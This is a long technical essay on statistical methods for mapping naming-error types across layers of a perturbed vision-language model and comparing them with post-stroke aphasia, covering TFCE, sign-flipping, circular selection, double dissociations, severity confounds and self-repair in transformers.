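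Searching along the layers for the highest correlation is riskier. The correlation for neologisms peaked at 0.17 in layer 8, and that for formal errors at 0.27 in layer 19. With 175 pictures, a single test of these values would give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.0003. Multiplying these by 40 to correct for the number of layers gives about 1 and 0.01. The neologism peak is therefore no higher than one would expect from picking the best of 40 layers. The peak for formal errors would remain significant even after this strict correction, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of the correlation for formal errors as near zero at every layer.

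The Bonferroni correction takes no account of how often neighbouring layers behave alike. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* could only narrow the perturbed layer down to a group of neighbouring layers. A real effect should therefore tend to spread over several adjacent layers, and a test that accounts for this spread can detect weaker effects. Brain-imaging researchers have long used this approach, called cluster-level inference.

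An example is *The canonical semantic network supports residual language function in chronic post-stroke aphasia* (2016), an fMRI study. The researchers kept only voxels with a p-value below 0.01, then discarded every cluster smaller than 126 voxels. They used 1,000 simulations to set that minimum size, aiming to limit the chance of a false cluster anywhere in the map to 1%.

They acknowledged that Eklund and colleagues had questioned such corrections earlier that year, especially for voxel thresholds looser than 0.001. But they pointed out that 0.01 was common in stroke research, that stroke patients vary so much that real effects are hard to detect, and that they had used a stricter limit for clusters than the usual 5%. The first two points are reasons to want a lenient threshold, but they don't show that the simulations were realistic. If real noise is smoother than the simulated noise,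 chance produces larger clusters than the simulations predict, and the minimum cluster size is too small.

The starting threshold is also arbitrary. If six neighbouring layers have t-values of 0.5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 3, a threshold of 2.5 gives a cluster of three layers, a threshold of 3.5 gives a single layer, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a cluster of five.

### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

TFCE avoids the choice by using every threshold up to the layer's own t-value and adding up the results. The score of layer l is

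TFCE(l) = Σₕ e(h)ᴱ × hᴴ × Δh.

Here h is the threshold, Δh is the step between thresholds, and e(h) is the length of the unbroken run of layers around l with t-values of at least h. The exponents E and H determine how much the length of the run and the height of the threshold count, respectively. The usual values for brain volumes are E = 0.5 and H = 2.

The table calculates the score of the layer with a t-value of 4 in the six-layer example, using steps of 1. (Real analyses use much smaller steps.)

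| Height | Length of the run | √length × height² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | √5 × 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 3 | √3 × 4 | 6.93 |
| 3 | 3 | √3 × 9 | 15.59 |
| 4 | 1 | √1 × 16 | 16.00 |
| Total | | | about 40.8 |

If all the other layers had t-values of zero, the same layer would score 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, so its neighbours raise its score by about a third. The weaker layers gain proportionally more from their neighbours. Each of the two layers with a t-value of 3 scores about 24.8 but would score 14 alone.

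A broad, moderate effect can score higher than a narrow, strong one. Five neighbouring layers with t-values of 3 would each score √5 × 14, or about 31.3, slightly more than the isolated layer with a t-value of 4. This helps if functions in a transformer spread over adjacent layers, but TFCE would be a poor way to find a function confined to a single layer.

The exponents affect this balance. With E = 1 instead of 0.5, the layer in the table would score 5 + 12 + 27 + 16 = 60, twice its score in isolation. The usual exponents suit three-dimensional images, where a voxel has neighbours on all sides. A layer has only two neighbours, or one if it is first or last, so there is no reason to expect the same exponents to be best for a row of 40 layers.

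A cluster that reaches the output gets a little less support than the same cluster in the middle of the model, because the row of layers ends there. A layer with a t-value of 4, a neighbour at 3 on each side and zeros beyond them would score about 40.2. If it were layer 39, the last in the row, it would have only one neighbour and score about 35.8.

A poor choice of exponents makes the method less sensitive, but it doesn't cause extra false positives if the researcher fixes the exponents in advance. The next step uses the same settings to calculate the scores that chance would produce.

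### Flipping the signs of whole seeds

A TFCE score of 40.8 has no meaning until one knows what scores would arise by chance. Sign-flipping provides this. If perturbing a layer made phonemic and semantic errors equally likely, then a seed with a contrast of +3 could just as easily have had a contrast of −3. A researcher can therefore reverse the signs of some seeds at random and see how high the scores still get:

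1. Pick a random sign for each seed and multiply all 40 of its contrasts by that sign.
2. Recalculate the t-value and the TFCE score of every layer.
3. Record the highest score anywhere in the map.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. For each layer, count how often the recorded maximum is at least as high as the layer's real score. The share of such cases, including the real arrangement as one of them, is the corrected p-value.

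A small example with five seeds and three layers shows how this works. The contrasts are in percentage points, and the example uses plain t-values instead of TFCE scores so that readers can check it by hand.

| Seed | Layer 10 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| t | 0 | 4.24 | 2.11 |

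With five seeds there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. At layer 30, all five contrasts are positive, so flipping any of their signs lowers the t-value there. None of the other 31 combinations gives a t-value as high as 4.24 at any of the three layers. The corrected p-value for layer 30 is therefore 1/32, or about 0.031, the smallest one-sided value that five seeds can give.

The evidence for layer 31 is weaker. At that layer alone, three of the 32 combinations give a t-value of at least 2.11, so the uncorrected p-value is 3/32, or 0.094. Two more combinations give a t-value of 3.2 at layer 10. The corrected p-value for layer 31 counts these too, because a researcher searching the whole map would have noticed that result, so it is 5/32, or 0.156.

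Comparing each layer with the maximum controls the family-wise error, because a map contains a false positive only if its highest chance score passes the threshold. This method is also less conservative than the Bonferroni correction, which would multiply layer 30's p-value of 1/32 by the three tests to give 0.094, so the layer would no longer be significant. With 40 layers and five seeds, no layer could pass the Bonferroni threshold.

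The researcher has to flip whole seeds, not individual layers, because one noise draw may push several neighbouring layers in the same direction, for instance if the seed selects the same positions in each. Flipping each layer separately would break up these runs. The simulated maps would have shorter clusters than chance produces, and an accidental cluster in the real map would look significant.

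More seeds allow smaller p-values. Ten seeds give 1,024 combinations of flips, but 50 give about 10¹⁵, which is far too many to try, so researchers use a random sample. With 9,999 random combinations plus the real arrangement, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

The formula for TFCE covers only positive t-values, so the researcher reverses all the signs and repeats the analysis to look for layers with more semantic errors. Searching in both directions doubles the chance of a false positive unless the researcher corrects for it. With five seeds, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/32, or 0.0625, so even a contrast with the same sign in every seed isn't significant at the 5% level.

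The same distinction between a consistent sign and a significant effect applies to the semantic trend in PRISM. The trend may not have reached significance because the effect was small, it varied between seeds, or there were too few seeds. The map therefore provides reliable evidence for only one half of a double dissociation, although some layer could still favour semantic errors.

Sign-flipping assumes that, without a real effect, the contrasts would be spread symmetrically around zero. This assumption can fail when errors are rare. For example, four seeds might have a contrast of −1 and a fifth +4 because it hit an unusually important set of units. The average is zero, but the method treats −4 as just as likely as +4, even though −4 might never occur. This matters less with many seeds, because the distribution of an average over many draws is closer to symmetrical than that of a single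 draw.

### The same contrast in patients

PRISM's subtitle is "naming-error dissociations in language models and post-stroke aphasia", but Yang and colleagues summarise only its results for the model. Mapping the same contrast in patients requires a different test. A researcher can restore the model after perturbing one layer and move on to the next, so every seed has a contrast at all 40 layers, whereas a patient has only one pattern of damage and therefore one contrast. For example, a patient who makes 20 phonemic and 8 semantic errors on the 175 pictures has a contrast of 11.4% − 4.6%, or about 6.9 points, and researchers cannot measure what it would have been if the damage were elsewhere.

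The usual solution is lesion-symptom mapping, with the contrast in place of the naming score. Researchers calculate a t-value for the effect of damage at each voxel and can apply TFCE to the resulting image. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffle the contrasts among the patients, which breaks the link between where a patient's damage is and which errors that patient makes. If the model includes lesion size, they shuffle only the part of the contrast that size doesn't explain. As with the layers, they record the highest score in the image after each shuffle.

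Significance means different things in the layer map and the patient map. The layer test described above checks whether perturbing a given layer produces more phonemic than semantic errors. The voxel test checks whether this difference is larger in patients with damage at that voxel than in patients without it. If every patient made 10 points more phonemic than semantic errors, wherever the damage was, the patient map would be blank. If perturbing any layer of a model produced the same difference, all 40 layers would be significant. Subtracting each seed's average difference across layers before testing would make the two maps more comparable.

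### New noise, new pictures and new models

When an imaging study finds an effect across 50 people, one can expect to find it in other people from the same population. Running one model with 50 noise seeds is closer to scanning one person 50 times, so an effect found across the seeds should appear with new noise in the same model.

In the November paper, Yang and colleagues correlated how often patients and the model named each picture correctly. Across seeds, the correlation ranged only from 0.488 to 0.508. When they resampled the 175 pictures instead, the 95% interval ran from 0.374 to 0.605, more than ten times as wide. A different set of pictures could therefore change the correlation much more than different noise could. A layer map may be just as sensitive to the choice of pictures, and a test across seeds would not detect this.

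The prompt also stays the same across seeds. The group asked "What is shown in this image?" in July and "What is the object in this picture?" in November, and told the model to name the picture in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*. Each version also asked for a single word. Running more seeds with one prompt can't show whether the wording matters, though it may well not.

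To draw conclusions about models in general, a researcher would need to treat separately trained models as the subjects. Each model would have one contrast per layer, averaged over its seeds, and the researcher would flip the signs of all of a model's contrasts together. Models with different numbers of layers would need a common scale, such as the percentage of the way from input to output. This would be a demanding study, because five models can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/32, however many seeds each has.

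### Small differences and uncertain edges

Given enough seeds, almost any difference becomes significant. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, an average difference of about 0.57 points (one picture out of 175) is significant with 50 seeds in a single two-sided test at the 5% level. With 5,000 seeds, a difference of about 0.055 points (a tenth of a picture per run) is enough.

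In practice, seeds may differ much less than this, because each seed's result is an average over thousands of answers. The usual standardised effect size, the mean divided by the standard deviation, isn't much help here. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.05 points, a difference of 0.1 points would have an effect size of 2, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. The difference in percentage points at each layer, given with the rates of both types of error, is more informative. Readers can then see whether a cluster reflects ten extra phonemic errors per test or a fraction of one.

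A significant cluster also doesn't have exact edges, because TFCE assigns a p-value to each layer but each layer's score depends on its neighbours. Using steps of 1, a layer with a t-value of 2 at the edge of a run of ten layers, all with t-values of at least 2, scores √10 × (1 + 4), or about 15.8. An isolated layer with a t-value of 3 scores only 14. The layer at the edge can therefore be significant when the isolated one isn't, even though its own t-value is lower.

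The correlation with patients shows how uncertain a location along the layers can be. Yang and colleagues report a peak at layer 22, where the average correlation across seeds was 0.514 (95% interval 0.484 to 0.544). In their table of results for each layer, every value from layer 20 to layer 30 falls inside that interval. Testing the difference between two layers within each seed may be more sensitive and could locate the peak more precisely, but the published figures support a peak somewhere in layers 20 to 30 better than one at exactly layer 22.

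One way to measure the uncertainty about which layers belong to a cluster is to resample the seeds with replacement, recompute the map, and repeat this a thousand times, counting how often each layer falls in the cluster. A layer that falls in the cluster in 98% of the samples belongs to it more reliably than one that does so in 55%, even if both are significant in the original map.

### Circular selection and held-out splits

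Selection becomes circular when researchers use the same data to choose a layer and to measure the effect there. Suppose there are no real differences at any of 40 layers, and the average contrast at each layer has a standard error of 1 point. If the layers are independent, the expected value of the highest average is about 2.2 points. Reporting the contrast at that layer would present noise as an effect of about 2 points, which would disappear with new seeds. Selection also tends to exaggerate real effects, because layers are more likely to pass the threshold when noise increases their contrast.

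Sign-flipping avoids circularity in its corrected p-values by repeating the search for the highest score after every flip. The analysis becomes circular if someone selects the significant layers and then runs an ordinary t-test on them with the same data, or reports their average contrast as if they had chosen the layers in advance.

The November paper contains an example of selection without such a correction. Yang and colleagues perturbed four smaller models, with one seed each, and searched the grid for the condition where each model's accuracy across pictures was most like that of patients. They considered only conditions with an accuracy between 5% and 95%. For LLaVA-7B, the best correlation was 0.209, with a p-value of 0.006. But this model has 32 layers, so its grid has 3,200 conditions. If there were no real relationship and all of these conditions qualified, about ten should have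 a positive correlation with a p-value that low. Even if only a third qualified, about three should.

The p-value of 0.006 would be appropriate if the researchers had chosen that condition in advance. To correct for searching across conditions, they could shuffle the pictures many times and find the best condition again each time. The real correlation would be convincing if it exceeded nearly all of the best correlations from the shuffled data. This is the same principle as recording the highest score in a layer map.

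Held-out splits deal with circularity more directly. A researcher might find a cluster with 25 seeds, fix its boundaries, and then measure the contrast in those layers with another 25. Noise that exaggerated the contrast in the first half does not affect the second, so the estimate of the effect is unbiased. However, splitting lowers sensitivity, because halving the number of seeds reduces a typical t-value by a factor of √2. A t-value of 4 with all 50 seeds would be about 2.8 in each half.

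The second half of the data can properly test the result only if it isn't used to choose the analysis. If a researcher tries several TFCE settings or ways of grouping errors and keeps the one that replicates best, they have used the second half to choose. Repeated random splits reuse the same seeds, so a cluster that appears in 100 of them has not passed 100 independent tests.

A clean split can't reveal a mistake that both halves share. When Yang and colleagues divided their 50 seeds into two halves, the model's accuracy on each picture was almost identical in both, with a correlation of 0.9998. A classifier that mistakes neologisms for nonwords would make the same mistakes in both halves, and so would a model that misreads certain drawings.

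A harder test would be to find the cluster with 88 pictures and look for it again with the other 87, which would show whether it depends on particular words. The short account of PRISM mentions held-out splits but does not specify whether Guan and colleagues divided the seeds, the pictures or both. If they divided only the seeds, the replication makes it unlikely that the deep cluster was due to noise, but does not show whether other pictures would produce it.

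## When a difference between error types shows specialisation

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage affects one ability more than another. It is also a dissociation when perturbing a group of layers produces more phonemic than semantic errors. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what they can infer from dissociations, and most of their arguments also apply to layer maps.

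### Single and double dissociations

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defines a single dissociation as much better performance on one task than on another. For example, a patient known as KT could read all the regular words and made-up words in a test, but only 47% of the irregular ones. (An irregular word is one like "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint".)

KT may have lost a mechanism that only irregular words need, or irregular words may just be harder. Neural networks that learn to read take longer to learn irregular words and lose them after less damage. If people are similar, damage anywhere in the reading system would affect irregular words first.

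A second patient, WB, makes this explanation less plausible. WB read 90% of real words correctly but couldn't read even the simplest made-up words. If irregular words were simply harder, WB should have lost those first. The two opposite patterns form a double dissociation, from which researchers traditionally conclude that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the system. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) argued for drawing such conclusions from single patients.

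Two opposite patterns can still come from the same kind of damage at different levels of severity. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, citing Tim Shallice's 1988 book on neuropsychology. Suppose naming pictures and repeating words use the same resource, and naming collapses once half of it is gone, while repetition declines gradually. A mildly affected patient might score 95% on naming and 80% on repetition, and a severely affected one 28% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so severity explains the whole pattern.

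*Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* describes one patient who named 95% of pictures but repeated only 60% of words, and another who named 28% of pictures but repeated every word. Each patient did better than the other on one task. Loss of a single resource can't explain this pattern if losing more of it makes both tasks harder.

The two patients may still be outliers. They came from a group of 30 in which naming and repetition scores correlated at 0.73. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism, and argues that they come from the tails of a bell curve. Suppose the difference between two scores varies around zero with a standard deviation of 15 points. Among 200 patients, about five would do better on the first task by more than 30 points, and about five would do better on the second by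 as much. Picking one patient from each group would produce a double dissociation. A layer map is less vulnerable because it tests the average over many seeds.

### Specialisation without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that pronounced words through their meaning and had no separable components. Damaging the network could still produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words.

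*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections, which feed the network's activity back into it. They therefore depended less on the feed-forward connections, which carry activity from spelling to meaning. Damaging the feed-forward connections affected abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones affected concrete words more, even though neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

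Bullinaria argues that damage to a large network with distributed processing produces only single dissociations if researchers avoid confounds, and thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. But the confounds can be subtle. For example, Bullinaria says that general damage can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity each make a word more resistant to damage.

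Plaut's result is a problem for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, but less of a problem for claims about specialisation, because the two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Layers could be specialised in the same way without forming separate stages. Suppose that semantic errors make up 70% of all semantic and phonemic errors when layer 0 is the target, and that this share falls by one percentage point per layer. It would be 65% at layer 5 and 35% at layer 35, which is a double dissociation, but there would be no point where one stage ends and the next begins.

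Chater concludes that double dissociations are not, in general, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

### One reliable direction and one trend

The deep phonemic cluster in PRISM has no reliable semantic counterpart, so it is only a single dissociation. The objection about difficulty applies because phonemic errors may be easier to produce.

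The July data from Yang and colleagues suggest that they are. Formal and nonword errors together made up 7.4% of all answers and semantic errors only 2.3%, so the average contrast is about +5 points. Unless this average is subtracted first, a positive contrast in the deep layers is unremarkable, and the layers without one need explaining.

An effect that is significant only in the deep layers doesn't show that those layers differ from the others. The table shows two invented cases in which each contrast has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent.

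| | Deep layers | Middle layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +3 (t = 3) | −1.5 (t = −1.5) | 4.5 (t ≈ 3.2) |
| Case 2 | +3 (t = 3) | +1.5 (t = 1.5) | 1.5 (t ≈ 1.1) |

In both cases, only the deep layers have a significant effect, but only in case 1 is there good evidence that the two groups of layers differ. To find out which case applies, researchers have to test the difference between the groups, which is an interaction like the one in the 1996 critique of cognitive subtraction. They can calculate this difference for each seed, since every seed has a contrast at every layer.

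The semantic trend in PRISM had a consistent sign, so the result looks more like case 1. A direct test might well show that the deep layers differ from the rest. Even if it did, the double dissociation would be incomplete, because a contrast of −1.5 with a standard error of 1 is only weak evidence that semantic errors outnumber phonemic ones anywhere.

### How severity can imitate specialisation

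Even two significant effects in opposite directions might not show specialisation. Suppose that mild disruption anywhere in a model leads to 20% semantic and 5% phonemic errors, while strong disruption leads to 10% semantic and 20% phonemic errors. If two layers do the same work but one is more fragile, the same noise could cause strong disruption when applied to the fragile layer and mild disruption when applied to the other.

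| | Disruption | Semantic errors | Phonemic errors | Phonemic minus semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust layer | mild | 20% | 5% | −15 points |
| Fragile layer | strong | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

Each layer produces more of one error type than the other layer does, which looks like a strong double dissociation, but a difference in severity could still explain it. The same pattern in two patients on two tasks would rule out severity, because more damage should make both tasks harder. Semantic errors, however, first become more common as damage increases and then less common as other errors replace them.

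The November paper by Yang and colleagues suggests the example is realistic. Across about 200,000 runs, the share of semantic errors correlated at about 0.65 with the share of correct answers, but at −0.05 with the share of nonwords. Semantic errors therefore tend to occur when the model still names many pictures correctly.

The remedy is to compare layers at the same accuracy instead of the same noise level. The next table extends the example to three noise levels.

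| Noise | Robust layer: correct | Robust layer: contrast | Fragile layer: correct | Fragile layer: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 85% | −6 | 65% | −15 |
| Medium | 65% | −15 | 20% | +10 |
| Strong | 20% | +10 | 2% | +8 |

At medium noise, the two layers' contrasts differ by 25 points, but this apparent specialisation disappears when the layers are compared at equal accuracy. Both have a contrast of −15 at 65% correct and +10 at 20% correct.

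For a real map, researchers could estimate how the contrast changes with accuracy for each layer and seed, calculate its value at 70%, 50% and 30% correct, and run the usual test along the layers on each set of values. If the deep cluster remained, a difference in overall accuracy could no longer explain it. The match would still be imperfect, because layers with the same accuracy could have very different amounts of damage. For example, reaching 50% correct might require adding noise to a few units of an early layer but to nearly all the units of a late one.

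Whether severity could explain the PRISM cluster depends on which layers are fragile. In the July data, accuracy was lowest when the researchers perturbed layer 0 and highest when they perturbed layer 39. In the two-layer example, this pattern would produce phonemic errors in the early layers and semantic errors in the late ones, the opposite of what Guan and colleagues found. On this reasoning, the deep cluster appeared despite the confound, which would make it more convincing.

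However, phonemic errors don't keep increasing with severity. At the lowest noise level in the July grid, 52% of the model's non-words sounded similar to the target, but at the highest level only 38% did. The November paper reports that perturbing the first few layers led to no response about 55% of the time, correct answers 25% of the time and neologisms 15% of the time, which leaves only about 5% for all other errors. If extreme disruption of a fragile early layer reduced semantic errors to 2% and phonemic errors to 4%, its contrast would be +2, compared with +10 for a late layer under strong disruption. Severity alone would then produce a phonemic cluster in the late layers.

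The direction of the confound may also depend on the range of noise. In February, Fridriksson and colleagues used a grid with much weaker noise and found that the early layers were more robust. If the late layers are more fragile, even the simple two-layer example predicts a deep phonemic cluster. The published accuracy figures therefore can't rule out severity, and doing so requires a map at matched accuracy.

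### When one kind of error crowds out another

The shares of correct answers and of each error type add up to 100%, so when one rises, others must fall. This can change the contrast even when the balance between phonemic and semantic errors stays the same.

Suppose that perturbing layer X makes the model fail to respond to 20% of pictures. Perturbing layer Y has the same effect, but also makes the model fail to respond to half of the remaining pictures.

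| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 30% |
| Semantic | 4% | 2% |
| Phonemic | 12% | 6% |
| Other wrong answers | 4% | 2% |
| No response | 20% | 60% |
| **Phonemic minus semantic:** | | |
| as a share of all answers | 8 points | 4 points |
| as a share of all errors | 20 points | 5.7 points |
| as a share of errors other than no response | 40 points | 40 points |

The ordinary contrast is twice as large at layer X, although both layers have three phonemic errors for every semantic one. Dividing by the total number of errors widens the gap, because that total includes failures to respond. The contrast is equal at the two layers only when the denominator excludes those failures.

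A log-ratio avoids the choice of denominator:

L = ln(P/S),

where P is the share of phonemic errors and S is the share of semantic errors. L is zero when the two are equally common, and positive when phonemic errors are more common. In the example, it is ln 3, or about 1.10, at both layers. It would also treat two layers as equal if one simply produced three times as many errors of both types.

However, a log-ratio doesn't remove the severity confound. In the earlier example, L would be ln(5/20) = −1.39 for the robust layer and ln(20/10) = +0.69 for the fragile one. A layer map therefore needs correction for both problems.

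Log-ratios are also unreliable when errors are rare. They are undefined when either count is zero, which will often happen because the model makes only about four semantic errors per 175 pictures on average. Adding 0.5 to both counts is a common way to avoid this, but it can make a result based on a few errors look more extreme than one based on many. Three phonemic errors and no semantic ones give ln(3.5/0.5) = 1.95, while 12 phonemic and 3 semantic errors give ln(12.5/3.5) = 1.27. It is better to add up the counts from many conditions with similar accuracy before calculating the ratio.

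### Do patients and the model fail on the same pictures?

Correcting the counts doesn't establish what a phonemic error is in a model with no stage for assembling sounds. In November, Yang and colleagues approached this question by testing whether patients and the model make the same kinds of error on the same pictures. Comparing totals wouldn't show this, because a model can match a patient's total number of semantic errors while making them on different pictures.

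They used naming data from 88 people with chronic aphasia, who had taken the 175-picture test in a total of 1,007 sessions, and from LLaVA with 50 seeds. For each type of response, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave it and by how often the model did, then correlated the two rankings.

The researchers predicted from LLaVA's design that formal errors and neologisms would occur on different pictures in patients and the model, while error types that depend on meaning and word choice would occur on the same ones. They argue that assembling a spoken word involves retrieving individual speech sounds, arranging them into syllables with stress, and having access to words that differ by a single sound. LLaVA's text tokens don't provide any of this.

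| Response | Predicted to align? | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated | yes | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | unclear | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Mixed | yes | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Nonword | unclear | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Semantic | yes | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Formal | no | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Neologism | no | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

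As predicted, six error types aligned and two didn't. Yang and colleagues point out that rarity can't explain the exceptions, because formal errors were more than twice as common as semantic ones (6.3% compared with 2.7%). They conclude that choosing a word and assembling its sounds are separate stages in people, and that the model has only the first.

The evidence for a sharp boundary is weaker than the six-to-two split suggests, because finding one correlation significant and another non-significant doesn't test whether they differ. The intervals for semantic and formal errors overlap, and a rough calculation that treats their correlations as independent gives a p-value just under 0.05 for the difference. The difference between formal errors and correct answers is much clearer. The researchers could test each difference properly by resampling the pictures and recalculating both correlations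 each time.

Several error types may also align just because patients and the model find the same pictures hard, since a hard picture leaves more room for every kind of error. For example, patients named the stethoscope correctly 16% of the time and the model 24% of the time. Their errors often differed, though. For the stethoscope, the most common error was a nonword in patients and a semantic error in the model. Failing to respond was the most common error for both on 117 pictures, but no other error type was the most common for both on any picture. Correlating each type's share of the errors, instead of its share of all answers, would reduce the influence of difficulty.

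One of the paper's supporting arguments appears to get the direction of a correlation wrong. Yang and colleagues write that the model matched severely affected patients less well because those patients make more phonological errors. But they report a correlation of −0.75 between the quality of the match and a score that is higher for milder aphasia. Taken at face value, this means the model matched severely affected patients better.

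The result also depends on the software. When the researchers ran the same LLaVA model in their second program, only one or two error types aligned, as in the smaller models they tested with that program.

The model's nonword errors aligned with those of patients, but its formal errors didn't. This is the most important finding for a layer map, because the phonemic contrast adds the two error types together. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model produces nonwords when its representation of the meaning is weak, whereas patients' formal errors depend on which words sound similar. Patients also produced more nonwords for longer words, but the model didn't. A "phonemic" error in the model may therefore have a different cause from one in a patient, even when the responses look alike.

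### A sound stage or garbled spelling?

The deep phonemic cluster may mean that the deep layers do something similar to the second stage of Dell's theory, working out the form of a word after the model has selected a meaning. The lack of sounds in the model's vocabulary doesn't rule this out, because English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation, and a model trained on rhymes and puns could learn something about how words sound. Yang and colleagues wrote in their November paper that such models lack phonological encoding entirely, but in their July paper they attributed the shortage of formal errors to difficulty in finding similar-sounding words, "not an absence of phonemic structure".

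The July paper reports that formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, were absent from the typical progression of errors as the perturbation of layers 30–39 became stronger. A cluster in those layers would therefore consist mostly of nonwords. This counts against the idea that the deep layers process sound, since one would then expect perturbing them to produce formal errors. The lack of a word-length effect also counts against it, because longer words have more sounds to get wrong.

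Alternatively, perturbing the deep layers may garble the spelling of a word that the model has already chosen. Long words often consist of several tokens. If the model splits "stethoscope" into "st", "eth" and "oscope", for example, and noise changes only the second token, the result is a nonword that begins and ends like the target, even though the process doesn't involve sound.

The July team's re-scoring of the responses fits this explanation. The typical nonword preserved only a third of the target's sounds. Yang and colleagues interpret most of the nonwords that had little overlap with the target as shortened or degraded versions of words related to it in meaning. For instance, a model that was about to call a butterfly a "beetle" might produce "beetl". Because this shares its first sound with "butterfly", it would count as a phonemic error in the subtraction under the naming test's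 broad definition, even though the original mistake was semantic.

If many nonwords arise this way, a deep phonemic cluster could appear because perturbing late layers damages the spelling of semantic errors. The re-scoring doesn't establish this, because a nonword that overlaps little with the target didn't necessarily come from a related word. Researchers could test whether the nonwords resemble related words more than they resemble random words.

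Garbled spelling seems the more likely explanation for most of the cluster. Yang and colleagues argued in November that PRISM and their picture-by-picture study converge independently, because both single out phonological errors and the deeper half of the model. But the two studies share a model and most of their authors. They also assign different functions to the deeper half. In the picture-by-picture study, similarity to patients was greatest at layer 22, which the researchers interpret as a layer for processing meaning.

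Words whose spelling differs from their sound could help separate the two explanations. The July paper's example of "Pair" for a pear fits both, since the words sound identical and share three of their four letters. "Knife" would be a better target because "nife" and "kife" each leave out one letter, but only "nife" still sounds like "knife". If perturbing the deep layers produced errors like "nife" much more often than errors like "kife" across many such words, that would be evidence that those layers represent sound. If both kinds were about equally common, garbled spelling would be enough to explain them.

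## What the position of a layer can and cannot show

Both explanations of the deep phonemic cluster assume that the errors arise in the deep layers. A layer map can't establish this, because it shows which layer researchers added noise to, and the errors may arise anywhere between that layer and the output.

A brain region exchanges signals with some regions and not with others, and many of the connections run in both directions. In a transformer, influence runs one way, from each layer to all the later ones. If noise in a layer makes the model call a sheep a "sheeb", there are at least three possible reasons:

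- The layer helps to work out how to write "sheep".
- The layer passes on something that a later layer needs in order to write "sheep".
- The layer has no special connection with word forms, but the layers after it can't correct the damage.

### Damage that later layers undo

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed how much later layers can correct. They gave a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They then replaced the output of one layer's attention block with its output for a different prompt, and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.)

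They distinguished two effects. The direct effect is the change in the logit if every other part of the model keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the reactions of later layers:

total effect = direct effect + changes in what later layers add.

In the middle of the model, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though a fault should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Later layers restored about 70% of the loss, partly because another attention block contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less when that token had lost support. No parts of the model were switched off at random during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't explain this self-repair.

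Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found that models compensate when the output of a single attention head is replaced. They tested several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

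Possibly 30% of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. If the stream shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3.

The noise in the layer experiments may well have the opposite effect, because it makes the perturbed weights larger on average. If the residual stream grew by 20%, the same logit would fall to 12.5. All the other logits would shrink by the same factor, so the most likely token would not change, but the probabilities would be more evenly spread. Results about self-repair after removal therefore don't automatically apply to weight noise.

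Researchers disagree in newer work about what self-repair is. One view is that the model has backups that stay idle until something fails. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main heads changes the model's 2.57-logit preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits. Removing eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

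Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating parts are active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution of another neuron r further on was close to a straight line:

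E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Suppose own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1. In the intact model, the neuron contributes −0.5, which counts against the right verdict. When the main signal is removed, it contributes +0.5. The neuron's response to the signal has not changed, although it looks like a backup that has just switched on. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

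Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the doses in between, which is good evidence against a switch in this task. But the researchers selected neurons linked to words for true and false, and the lines held only within the normal range of the signal. The noise in the naming experiments is probably far outside that range.

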